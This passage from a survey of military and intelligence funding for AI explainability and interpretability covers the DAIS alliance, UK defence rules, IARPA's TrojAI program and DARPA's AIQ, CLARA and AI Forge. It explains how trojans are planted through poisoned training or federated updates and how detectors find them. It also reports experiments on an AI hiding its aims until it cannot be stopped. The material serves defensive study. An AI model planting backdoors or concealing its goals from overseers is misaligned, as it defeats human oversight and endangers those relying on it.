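They also warned that a map highlighting meaningless patches may make the system seem alien to users, while one highlighting sensible features may only confirm what users already believed. They suggested adding counterfactual cases, which show what would have changed the answer, and telling users plainly when an explanation is only an approximation.

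*Beyond Expertise and Roles*, a 2021 paper on the people who use interpretable machine learning, argues that frameworks that sort people by role are too coarse and tend to confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor, for example, might want the same detailed view of individual cases as a developer without having a developer's expertise. The paper also objects that these frameworks treat roles as relatively static. That objection applies well to armed forces, where an analyst who reports a suspected fault temporarily does an examiner's work. The underlying observation that different people need different explanations has lasted better than the role categories. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) likewise argues that regulators and auditors may need a formality that conflicts with the simplicity users want.

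Some of the alliance's vocabulary reached civilian research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): An Engineering Perspective*, a survey from 2021, also has categories for ethicists and theorists. Its list of who counts as an ethicist closely matches that of Preece and colleagues, including the journalists, economists and politicians. Both papers call for post-hoc explanations with "policy and ontology elements" to give people confidence that a system "does the right thing". Two papers are unlikely to have arrived at such odd wording independently, so the overlap is a small but direct sign that defence-funded research affected how others described the field, although researchers can borrow a list of audiences without changing their methods.

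### What the alliance built

The alliance's approach to trust combined explanations of a system's outputs with estimates of its uncertainty, whereas DARPA's program had concentrated on explanations. Under the alliance's approach, an analyst who sees a score of 0.93 for a truck would also learn whether the frame resembles anything in the training data. Uncertainty estimates do not explain a decision, but they may help users calibrate their reliance just as well, because they show users when to be careful.

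Researchers in the alliance also asked people which explanations they preferred. According to DAIS ITA, people preferred similar examples when the system classified images, audio or sensor readings, and LIME when it classified text. Preference is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful or improves decisions.

Selective Relevance, which works on live video and sound, was the new explanation method best suited to field use. It builds on deep Taylor decomposition, which divides a network's output score among the neurons in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Selective Relevance separates the pixels that matter because of movement from those that matter because of appearance, and shows the user the most important fast-changing ones. In a video of an explosion, it highlighted the origin of the blast and parts of the leading edge of the debris cloud. It can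 run on a small processor close to the sensor, so a soldier with a poor connection to headquarters could use it.

DAIS ITA also argues that the method protects against deception, since an enemy would have to fool several sensors at once, rather than one camera, and produce plausible explanations for the false result. But this argument holds only if the operator can tell a plausible explanation from an implausible one, and if the network has learned to combine the sensors instead of relying mostly on one.

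In one project, DAIS ITA researchers examined the tests used to judge saliency maps. A common test deletes pixels in the order of importance given by the map and records how quickly the network's score falls. The researchers used methods from psychometrics, the field that studies whether questionnaires and exams measure anything consistently. Different tests ranked the maps differently for the same image and model, and averages over many images also varied widely. DAIS ITA concluded that the existing tests are "highly unreliable". A developer could therefore make a saliency method look good by choosing a favourable test.

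Through this project, the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Army Research Laboratory supported researchers who showed that a popular way of checking explanations did not work, and who published the finding at a leading AI conference. This is evidence against the idea that military sponsors pay only for explanations that reassure users. However, the result was far from any application. DAIS ITA put it at level 1 on the nine-point scale that governments use for technological readiness, while Selective Relevance was at level 3 or 4.

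The alliance also invested in models built from the start to be readable by people. Its FastLAS software learns logical rules from examples, like those in an expert system, so an engineer doesn't have to write each one. A related system, NSL, uses ordinary neural networks to turn images or sound into labels and then learns rules about those labels. In a surveillance task, for example, a rule might raise an alert when two trucks stop beside a fuel store within ten minutes. DAIS ITA reports that this approach needed a thousand to ten thousand times less training data than deep learning alone, which would be valuable to armies for events they have rarely recorded.

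The rules make only part of the system more readable. An analyst can inspect and correct the rule about fuel stores, and can see which labels triggered it. But the network that labeled the vehicles as trucks is as opaque as before, so a trojan in that network could feed the rules false labels. The combination resembles the older expert systems, with the hardest part of the problem moved into the step that supplies the facts.

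Another group worked directly on trojans in federated learning, where each partner trains a copy of a model on its own secret data and sends only the weight changes to a central server, which combines them. The group showed that a dishonest partner could alter its contribution so that the shared model misclassified chosen inputs but otherwise appeared normal. Their defence, which doesn't require anyone to understand what the model has learned, kept only the largest changes from each partner and capped their size, limiting how far one partner could move the model. Coalitions need such a defence because their members share models without fully trusting one another.

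DAIS ITA reports that several of the alliance's results were moving into more advanced civil and military programs. Few of the methods described here had gone beyond laboratory demonstrations when the alliance ended. Like DARPA's program, it left behind mostly papers, open software and trained people.

### British rules on understanding AI

The UK Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in June 2022, in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022). One of them, "understanding", requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers explicitly provide ways for them to do so, according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a post from RTAU, the government unit that advised the ministry. The principle covers more people than DARPA's end user, but what it requires depends heavily on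 how "relevant" and "appropriately" are interpreted.

In November 2024, the ministry filled in some of the detail by issuing *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive usually known as JSP 936. It applies to all defence projects that develop or use AI, with exceptions such as web search and low-risk office software. It also applies to researchers, even at the earliest stage of a technology. The directive came too late to affect DAIS, but it may affect research the ministry funds now.

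In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. Project teams must identify every group that deals with the system and analyse how much each group needs to understand. The ministry's list of possible groups includes designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces. Teams should give each group a suitable explanation and set up the mechanisms for doing so, but neither is compulsory. The principle from 2022 remains compulsory, however, and where a system may cause harm, the team must have a plan to reduce that harm, which must include "sufficient understanding of the AI behaviour". A team could still comply without using any particular method of explanation.

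The ministry doubts that such methods always work. It accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be "difficult or impossible", and argues that what matters is how effectively the system performs, which makes testing and evaluation "critically important". Of the six questions that Gunning put to DARPA's bidders, the ministry is willing to leave unanswered why the system did something, as long as tests show when it succeeds and when it fails.

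Relying on tests is defensible, and for many systems it is better than relying on an unchecked saliency map. But tests cover only the conditions their designers thought to include, so a trojan will go undetected in any test that lacks its trigger. The ministry deals with this separately by requiring teams to analyse security threats, including those in the supply chain. Mechanistic interpretability could in principle contribute to that analysis, but the directive places the problem under security and reliability rather than understanding.

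The ministry also writes in the directive that designers and operators may deeply understand how a machine learning system makes decisions from its weights, which is harder to accept. A designer knows the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. By the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, this does not amount to deep understanding, because the designer usually cannot use the weights to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar input.

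Other provisions address reliance on AI without requiring explanations. The ministry warns that a language model's outputs can be wrong but credible, and so mislead users. When a system gives advice, teams should identify other sources of the same information, and where those sources come from, to judge how much the system might influence the operator. Project teams must also weigh the risk of "unpredictable and opaque behaviour" when they choose AI over an existing technology, though the ministry doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

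Teams must consider secrecy, privacy and intellectual property before they reveal how a system works. If they have good reason to withhold the details, they should find another way to achieve sufficient understanding. Tomsett and colleagues had raised this conflict between secrecy and understanding with the example of the target. A supplier could also cite these concerns to refuse white-box access, which would rule out most of the methods that alignment researchers use.

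The directive's attention to different audiences resembles the work of the DAIS alliance. Dstl took part in DAIS, and DAIS ITA reports that members presented their ideas about trust at a British defence event on AI. Direct influence on the ministry's officials is plausible, but the resemblance alone cannot establish it, because the same idea was already common in civilian writing. For example, *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) matches a scheme of developers, users, deployers and affected people to the categories in the EU's AI Act.

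Advice written for project teams puts more weight on explanation than the directive does. The AI Knowledge Tree, a set of online discussion cards created in collaboration with Dstl, says in *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* that the principle combines transparency, explainability and training suited to the context. According to the card *Principles into Practice*, supervisors need a broad view of performance and risk, while developers need the model's architecture, the history of its data, and its potential failures and vulnerabilities. Another card interprets JSP 936 as calling for explainable designs so that operators can understand and predict what a system will do. A team that followed the cards might focus on building an explanatory display, though the ministry's own argument would probably lead it to do more testing.

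The second part of JSP 936, which contains the ministry's more detailed guidance, is not available to the general public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. The public therefore cannot see all the requirements for explanation that British suppliers must meet. The ministry describes the published directive as an "ideal end state" because many of the tools needed to comply were still in development.

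Outside analysts have found gaps between the directive and practice. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the ministry requires continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model, but has yet to turn this into concrete contract terms. According to a summary on the website Pulse Augur, Cockburn and Farrow's 2026 report *AI Assurance in UK Defence* reviews the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a later handbook that asks for "system cards", which record the risks and environment of a whole system. The firm tells suppliers that they will need evidence about the whole system as well as measurements of the model. A supplier could provide such evidence through trials with users and equipment, without examining the network's internal activity.

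### What Dstl paid for after the alliance

In May 2022 Dstl invited bids for a project that would reuse existing explanation methods to find weaknesses in neural networks that process camera images (*Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems*, 2022). The project aimed to identify the kinds of input that would make a network fail, and then write rules to protect it from them. For example, if a saliency map showed that a truck detector depended heavily on a small patch of roof, researchers could test whether a sticker there changed the detector's output and design a check for such stickers.

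These explanations would be for developers and the people responsible for security. They would be closer to what an alignment researcher wants than a display for an analyst would be, because they are meant to show how the model could go wrong in cases nobody has seen yet. Dstl wrote that explanation research might "tease out abstract vulnerabilities" in an algorithm. Researchers would have white-box access because they could use open-source networks or train their own.

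The terms of the contract favoured quick results. Dstl wanted applied solutions that showed promise for near-term use "over theoretical proofs", and allotted 85% of the work to applied research and 15% to a survey of existing methods. The researchers had to include a physical robot, test at least one network that detects objects and one that divides images into regions, and deliver a report and code by the end of March 2023. A team could adapt saliency maps to the task in about ten months, but would have had little time to work out the internal mechanisms of a vision network.

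Dstl also planned to divide each bid's technical score by its price, which gave cheaper bids an advantage. A bid with 70 points out of 100 and a price of £130,000 would beat a perfect bid costing £200,000. But Dstl insisted on proper controls, asked for a record of unsuccessful approaches, and required the supplier to publish all the research in open-access journals and conferences. These conditions would make the work more useful to civilian researchers than many commercial studies.

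Dstl has also shared costs with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a civilian agency that funds much of British university research. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* describes one project, AiTASHA, which began at a week-long workshop where about 60 academics, government scientists and people with defence problems to solve worked out proposals together. AiTASHA receives £1.25 million over two years to build "explainable, defensible AI" for intelligence analysts. It will recommend which existing data an analyst should look at first and which new data would be most useful to collect.

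The word "defensible" suggests a second audience, the people to whom analysts must justify their assessments. An explanation must therefore still hold up when an analyst passes it on, as in the example of an analyst and a commander that Tomsett and colleagues described. The project combines deep learning and statistics with research on human factors and ethics. Five institutions share £625,000 a year, which is roughly the least that Gunning had expected a single DARPA team to cost.

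Joint funding makes military influence harder to trace. Half the partnership behind AiTASHA is a civilian research council, but defence officials helped define its problem before the researchers wrote their proposal. Dstl also says it works with EPSRC to secure a supply of highly qualified staff for defence, so training people is an explicit aim here, as it was in some American programs.

The ministry also supports a more permanent centre. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* announced a joint venture with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, with money from the ministry's chief scientific adviser. IoT Insider's *Advancing the capabilities of artificial intelligence* reported that the centre's founders expected to create five to eight academic posts from September 2022. The centre's topics include "understanding the limits of AI models" and human-centric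 AI. Research on the limits of AI models could cover internal mechanisms, but it could equally consist of ordinary testing.

### Principles in NATO, Australia and the European Union

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI are explainability, lawfulness, responsibility, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias, according to the blog amahmud. Britain's defence ministry wants its allies to share a common approach, partly so that they can trust one another's systems. The DAIS researchers had started from the same concern. Endorsing explainability doesn't guarantee a common approach, because one ally could provide saliency maps and another could provide test results.

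Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not define an operational standard, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The article describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to act on a target recommended by AI, did not build or review the system, and cannot fully audit it. An explanation for that commander would have to be very short, so people with more time and better access to the system would have to do most of the useful checking earlier.

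The European Union's most detailed transparency rules are civilian. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it creates no duty to explain a targeting system to a commander. It can still affect military technology indirectly, because a company that sells the same image-recognition software to hospitals and armies must follow the civilian rules when selling to hospitals.

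Those rules are meant to serve citizens rather than military users. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* puts the needs of people with negligible expertise in AI first, since regulators want to address their concerns about bias, privacy and trust. Researchers have responded with conversational systems and explanations in ordinary language. A citizen contesting a decision and an analyst deciding whether to act on one may look at similar displays, but the citizen benefits from public disclosure, while the analyst's employer often needs secrecy. European researchers therefore had a strong civilian reason to work on post-hoc explanation, whatever their defence ministries wanted.

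### Civilian demand in China and South Korea

China and South Korea are a useful test of how far interest in explanation depended on DARPA. If their officials had copied the American program, we would expect them to share its distinctive concerns, such as helping users who must act on a machine's output trust it to the right degree. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiles the principles for trustworthy AI that various countries had adopted, with much of the material translated from a report by a Chinese research academy.

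The Chinese documents in the survey by Long and colleagues have other priorities. A convention on self-regulation in the AI industry, from August 2019, lists safety, privacy, clear responsibility and inclusiveness. It also contains a principle that Long and colleagues translate as "transparent and releasable", where "releasable" is almost certainly a mistranslation of the Chinese term for "explainable". A white paper on trusted AI from July 2021 has nearly the same list. In both documents, explanation is one condition for the wide use of AI products, along with the protection of personal data.

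South Korea's national ethical standards of December 2020 list transparency as one of ten requirements, alongside others such as human rights, privacy, safety and respect for diversity. Japan's civilian principles of March 2019 place transparency beside accountability, fair competition and education. Both documents are much closer to the European Union's ethics guidelines of April 2019 than to Gunning's briefing for bidders.

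These documents all appeared after DARPA's teams started work in 2017, so American influence is possible. But their content points to a domestic demand for rules that would make the public and businesses willing to accept AI. The content is weaker evidence about the origins of research, because a science agency can borrow DARPA's research agenda while its government writes ethical principles for its own reasons, and researchers in other countries read the same American papers.

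Long and colleagues' own survey reflects both military and civilian influences. They work at a British university, organise their account around the European principles and pay no particular attention to soldiers. Their reason for caring about explainability comes from civilian regulation, but the term "explainable AI" and a well-known example come from military research. They date the term to 2004, when van Lent and colleagues published their paper on the US Army's training game, and they cite DARPA's program as an effort to make AI easier for its users to understand.

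Concern about trustworthy AI did not automatically produce much work on explanation. According to Chinese figures that Long and colleagues cite, 63% of patents by April 2022 concerned privacy protection and only 10% concerned interpretability. They describe these as shares of all AI patents, but the figures make sense only as shares of patents on trustworthy AI. Companies seem to have found privacy easier to turn into products, or more urgent under the law. Patent counts exclude most academic research, including nearly all work in mechanistic interpretability, which researchers usually publish openly.

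The table compares the British projects and rules with the civilian documents. The audiences for the Chinese and South Korean principles are inferred from their content.

| Country or body | Audience for the explanation | Funder | Type of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US, DAIS alliance | Analysts, commanders, developers and investigators | UK Ministry of Defence and US Army Research Laboratory | Saliency maps, similar examples, uncertainty estimates and learned rules |
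| UK, Dstl vulnerability project | Developers and security staff | Ministry of Defence, through Dstl | Existing explanation methods, reused to find weaknesses |
| UK, AiTASHA | Intelligence analysts | Dstl and the civilian EPSRC | Recommendations about data, using deep learning and statistics |
| UK, JSP 936 | Every group that deals with a system | A rule, with no research fund attached | None prescribed, with most weight on testing |
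| European Union, AI Act | Users, affected people and regulators of civilian systems | A law, with no research fund attached | Post-hoc and conversational explanations in the related research |
| China, civilian principles | Consumers and industry | Principles only | None prescribed |
| South Korea, civilian principles | The general public | Principles only | None prescribed |

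## US programs that ask how models work inside

Since 2019, US agencies have increasingly paid researchers to find out what a model will do and why, as well as to explain its outputs to users. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, was the first to do so. It announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence program, TrojAI, in February 2019, about halfway through DARPA's Explainable AI program. DARPA started a program on mathematical guarantees in 2024 and two more in 2026, one on combining machine learning with logic and the other called AI Forge. These programs depend on a model's internals to very different degrees, and a method can use every weight in a network without anyone understanding what the weights do.

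### Deciding whether a model hides a trojan

An agency that buys a model to detect trucks may never see the footage the contractor used to train it, but still has to decide whether someone planted a trojan in the model before delivery. An IARPA program paid research teams to automate this decision. Each team wrote a detector, a program that examines a trained model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. According to the IARPA program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of the training.

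The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, which began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. In a typical round, the evaluators trained models and planted trojans in about half of them. They published a training set of these models so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept a test set on NIST's servers. They usually kept a holdout set there too, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test set. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran without an internet connection before posting the score on a public leaderboard. The evaluators trained 19,264 models in all, the largest with 9 billion weights.

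Teams never saw the hidden models. Reese and colleagues explain that IARPA wanted automatic tools, and that people with access to the models might have found trojans by studying inputs and outputs themselves. The rule made the scores credible, but it also meant that teams got no credit for explaining a verdict, so a team that understood how a trojan worked would have scored no better than one that had found a reliable statistical quirk.

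The choice of score affected what teams worked on. At first the main measure was cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, where p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the model is trojaned. For a clean model, the penalty was 2.3 if p was 0.9 and 6.9 if p was 0.999. Teams learned to move extreme probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without improving detection. The evaluators later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model above a random clean one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

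Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches that emerged, looks for statistical traces of a trojan without running the model. The simplest version uses a linear classifier that computes p = σ(a·w + b), where w is the list of the suspect model's weights and σ converts the result into a probability. The developer fits a and b to models known to be clean or trojaned. Reordering hidden neurons doesn't change a network's output, so two equivalent models may list the same weights in different orders. Sorting the weights within each layer removes that difference. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies this approach to TrojAI rounds and a separate 2022 competition, and notes that it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs.

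Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For each label t the truck detector can give, the software searches for a small pattern δ and a mask m, which sets where the pattern goes. A standard version minimises the average of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁ over many frames x. The first term is small when the altered frames receive the label t, and the second keeps the patch small. If a tiny patch turns almost any vehicle into a "civilian bus", while every other label needs a patch covering half the frame, this suggests that someone planted a trigger in the model. Text is harder because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so one TrojAI team replaced words with a continuous stand-in during the search.

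Weight analysis and trigger inversion both normally need white-box access, but they give the buyer different evidence. Weight analysis gives a probability, which nobody can check by hand. Trigger inversion also gives a candidate trigger, which a tester can add to new frames to see whether the label changes. This tests the trigger's causal effect on the label but doesn't identify which part of the network responds to it.

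### How well the detectors worked

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it required much more computing. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when teams had plenty of examples to compare. It was much less effective on large models, where a trojan's effect on the weights was statistically insignificant.

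In a 2024 round on language models, four teams scored a perfect 1.0. This was probably not luck, because if half of the twelve hidden models contained trojans, a detector guessing at random would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts. But the conditions were favourable. The evaluators had made every trojaned model by training an existing public model further, so a detector could compare the suspect model with the original. The triggers and responses were fixed phrases, each trojan had to work more than 95% of the time, and the round had no holdout set.

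The evaluators then tried the four winning detectors on twelve models whose trojans worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. A similar test on an earlier question-answering round lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so unreliable trojans are not always harder to find. They still matter for security, because an attacker who can show a camera the same symbol many times doesn't need the trojan to work every time.

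Many detectors had learned the peculiarities of a particular round. They worked fairly well when the model architecture changed, but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Methods developed for images had to be reworked considerably for text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models because of the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers, such as a topic of conversation. They also say that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean.

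False alarms widened the program's scope from sabotage to ordinary defects in training, which brought it closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. Detectors sometimes flagged models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, even though nobody had attacked them. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". If the truck detector relies on dirt roads to recognize trucks, an enemy could exploit that hidden weakness, just as it could exploit a planted response to a roof symbol.

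The evaluators also studied the "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that hides an undesirable aim until people can no longer stop it. They trained simple agents by trial and error, using a signal to represent the human observer and rewards that favoured such a turn. No agent developed the behaviour on its own, although the evaluators could easily plant something like it by poisoning the training data. The environments were too simple for this result to offer much reassurance about larger systems. Even so, an intelligence agency was paying for experiments on machine deception while DARPA's explainability managers regarded an AI apocalypse as a "distant curiosity".

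The paper that introduced trojan attacks on image classifiers appeared in 2017, two years before TrojAI began. Reese and colleagues describe the program's datasets as a standard in AI safety research, but admit they had hoped to engage more outside researchers.

### Experiments inside poisoned models

A small part of TrojAI is the clearest case of defence money paying for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, working under a Pentagon contract, tested whether sparse autoencoders could isolate a trojan. They used two language models that answer questions about a passage, one clean and one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the twelve layers of both models.

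They then compared which features were active in passages with and without the trigger. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both cases by the number active in either. If 40 features are active without the trigger, 40 with it, and 30 in both cases, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. A trojan feature should lower the overlap in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. As a control, the researchers used "talkative", a harmless word about as common as "playfully".

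The overlap was lower in several layers of the poisoned model, but it was also lower for harmless passages, so Reese and colleagues could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the trojan. The test used only one poisoned model. It also measured activity at neutral words elsewhere in the passage, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", and would therefore have missed a feature that responds only to the trigger. The autoencoders did find features for quantities, the recent past and music, so they may organise a model's ordinary concepts well but still be a poor way to search for a rare planted one.

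Linear probes did much better. In 40 poisoned language models, the same group calculated the average activations when a trojan was active and when it wasn't, then used the difference as a direction for classifying new inputs. The best probe for each trojan had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most of the signal had appeared by the fourth of 32 layers. How the attacker had trained the trojan affected the results most. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

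These probes can't replace a trojan detector, because the researchers had to train them on examples of each trigger at work. A probe might help an agency monitor a model for a trojan it already knows about. Reese and colleagues infer that most of the trojan behaviour appears around the fourth layer, but confirming that would take a causal intervention as well as a probe.

Another project tried to make recovered triggers readable. Trigger inversion on images often produces a smear of colour that no analyst would recognise. FEUD recovers such a pattern, then uses one model to describe it in words and another to redraw it as a natural image. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the true trigger from eight options, and FEUD had the second-best average among the entrants. For a clownfish trigger, 92% of people chose correctly, but for an apple only 3% did, below the 12.5% expected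 from guessing. FEUD had described the apple as a blue and green object in someone's hands. The redrawn image can be clear but wrong, like the sentence about the woodpecker in DARPA's earlier program.

IARPA spent years on detectors that only had to output a number. Reese and colleagues at the agency then listed the remaining needs, including methods that present their findings in a form "interpretable to human operators".

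### Guarantees instead of explanations

DARPA's next program on the subject is AI Quantified (AIQ). Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets out to test whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what generative AI systems can do. On the program's web page, *AIQ*, DARPA extends the aim to when and why a capability will or won't appear. It objects that current tests are like quizzes for people, and that there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording of a question.

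The call distinguishes three levels of capability:

- For specific problems, researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others. DARPA's target is a prediction within 5% of the measured value.
- For classes of problems, they predict performance across a whole type of task, or a combination of tasks.
- For "natural classes", they work out which model design suits a type of problem, such as whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

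DARPA suggests Lipschitz continuity as one mathematical tool. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, which limits how fast its output can change. Suppose the truck detector scores a frame at 0.93 and reports a truck at any score above 0.5. No change to the frame smaller than 0.43/L can then make it miss the truck. This guarantee holds even for changes that nobody has tested, and the operator doesn't need to know how the network recognises trucks. But for a large network, the smallest constant anyone can prove is often so big that the guarantee covers only tiny changes.

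DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Mathematicians and theorists develop the guarantees, and a separate group tests them on full-size models. DARPA barred any organisation from working in both areas, which prevents teams from testing their own theories. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract for the testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building a toolkit called MAGNET that checks the theorists' predictions against data, including deliberately difficult problems unlike the training material. Kitware says it is drawing on its experience with earlier DARPA programs on explainable AI, so some expertise from those programs has moved into evaluation.

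AIQ's goal of explaining "why" is more ambitious than its 5% target, which measures only how accurately a theory predicts performance. A theory could meet the target without identifying any cause inside the model or anticipating rare failures. If a trojan's trigger appears in one frame out of ten thousand, a prediction of average performance can be almost exactly right and give no warning of the trojan.

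Patrick Shafto reported on DARPA's AIQ program at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. In the abstract of the talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto writes that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The abstract describes progress after one year as a set of promising directions and gives no example of a guarantee that a team has achieved. DARPA had planned two 18-month phases from January 2025, so papers that acknowledge AIQ funding will be a better record of the program's results.

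### Explanations made of logic

DARPA's CLARA program aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). The agency was already funding automated reasoning in the 1980s. Proposals for CLARA were due in April 2026, and each project can receive up to $2 million for 15 months of work and an optional nine more. One group of teams develops the combined systems, and another builds a software library that connects them and traces explanations from end to end.

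Possible applications include medical decisions, supply chains and military planning. In planning, a neural network might estimate from an image that a bridge can carry 30 tonnes. A rule would then forbid any route on which the heaviest truck exceeds a bridge's limit. The planner could read every step the software actually took from the estimate to the rejected route. This is what DARPA means by logical explainability, and it gives a faithfulness that saliency maps and surrogates lack.

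The explanation is faithful only to the reasoning that starts with the rules. If a shadow made the network misjudge the bridge, the explanation would faithfully describe how the rules led to a bad decision. The British and American DAIS alliance had the same problem with its learned rules about trucks and fuel stores. Clancey's experience with MYCIN also suggests that a complete list of steps may not give users a reason they find helpful.

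According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA wants CLARA to overcome a trade-off between neural networks, which are widely useful but hard to explain, and logical systems, which people can verify but don't scale well. DARPA designed its Explainable AI program around a similar trade-off in 2016, but by 2021 the program's managers no longer considered that trade-off inherent. CLARA's bidders have to overcome theirs by changing the design of the system, so a researcher who studies the inside of an existing language model would have little to offer the program.

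### AI Forge's interpretability challenges

AI Forge has the most direct connection to mechanistic interpretability. It began with a sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. As DARPA quotes it, the plan calls for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. The agencies had to decide what interpretability meant and who should benefit from it, because the sentence didn't specify either.

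In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the AI chiefs of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. NSF describes the resulting guide, published in June, as a synthesis of industry and government views with 15 research challenges. DARPA then asked universities what they could contribute. Academic work still influenced the guide, because DARPA wants to "scale and operationalize recent advances in causal interpretability", a line of research that already existed.

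The table summarises the five challenges on interpretability.

| Challenge | What researchers should achieve | People DARPA wants to help |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Identify the internal mechanisms behind a decision and predict how they behave under stress | Operators, and secondarily scientists |
| Black-box analysis of long-term failures | Trace a failure to its origin many steps earlier without access to the model's internals | Operators |
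| Automated interpretability | Generate explanations for text, images, sound and other data, and keep checking them | Users in different roles |
| Interpretability of agents | Reconstruct the goals, plans, tool use and memory behind a series of actions | Operators |
| Evaluation for scientific discovery | Judge AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Scientists and others who rely on the results |

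Only the challenge on causal interpretability closely matches mechanistic interpretability as Sharkey and colleagues define it. The black-box challenge rules out access to a model's internals, and the last is mainly about evaluation. A university could therefore receive interpretability funding from AI Forge without examining a model's activations.

The challenge on automated interpretability shows that DARPA now treats faithfulness as a requirement. In 2016, the agency suggested that a system might use story generation to "rationalize" its reasoning. It now warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and make people trust a system too much. It wants continuous verification so that explanations don't themselves become a means of deception.

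### Causal accounts for operators

The June guide combines two demands that earlier researchers tended to separate. DARPA asks for "testable causal claims" about a model's internal mechanisms, and it wants these mechanisms to let "operators" accurately predict, explain and audit what the model does. In 2018, Preece and colleagues wrote that internal workings mostly interested developers and theorists, while users were interested in outward behaviour.

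With the truck detector, a research team could meet DARPA's demand in stages. The team might find activity that represents a dirt road, remove it during a run and see the truck score fall from 0.93 to 0.40. It would then predict that the detector will miss trucks on asphalt, and check this on new footage. The analyst would need only a warning that the detector is unreliable on paved roads, not the causal work supporting it.

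DARPA allows for this division of labour, since it asks for methods suited to particular user roles. However, the guide doesn't define "operator", and some of the tasks it gives operators, such as auditing an agent's planning, would normally fall to engineers or investigators. If "operator" includes engineers and investigators, the guide is much closer to what alignment researchers want. If it means an analyst on duty, researchers will have to spend part of a short project making their findings usable by the analyst. A team could also combine a good display with a weak causal account, and the reviewers would have to notice the weakness.

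DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes plans for several awards a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to one year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* reports that the first cycle capped each project's total budget at $1.5 million. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with strong groups in both mechanistic interpretability and adversarial attacks has to choose between them. At the end of a project, the team demonstrates its results to a governing council. A causal method that works on one model could suit this format, but a slow attempt to understand a model's features in general would be harder to finish in time.

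DARPA received nearly 130 responses and says this "validates the urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. The number shows that universities want to take part, but it is poor evidence of demand for interpretability, since the request also covered control and adversarial robustness, and universities have a reason to answer any notice that may lead to funding. DARPA asked each university to rank the three subjects, and those rankings would be a better measure.

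By October 2026, the program had changed its list of challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* outlines a second cycle with only two interpretability challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The guiding question is whether researchers can detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and work out how to correct it. The June challenge on scientific discovery has moved to a new research area, AI assurance, which also covers whether a system still deserves trust for a particular mission as conditions change.

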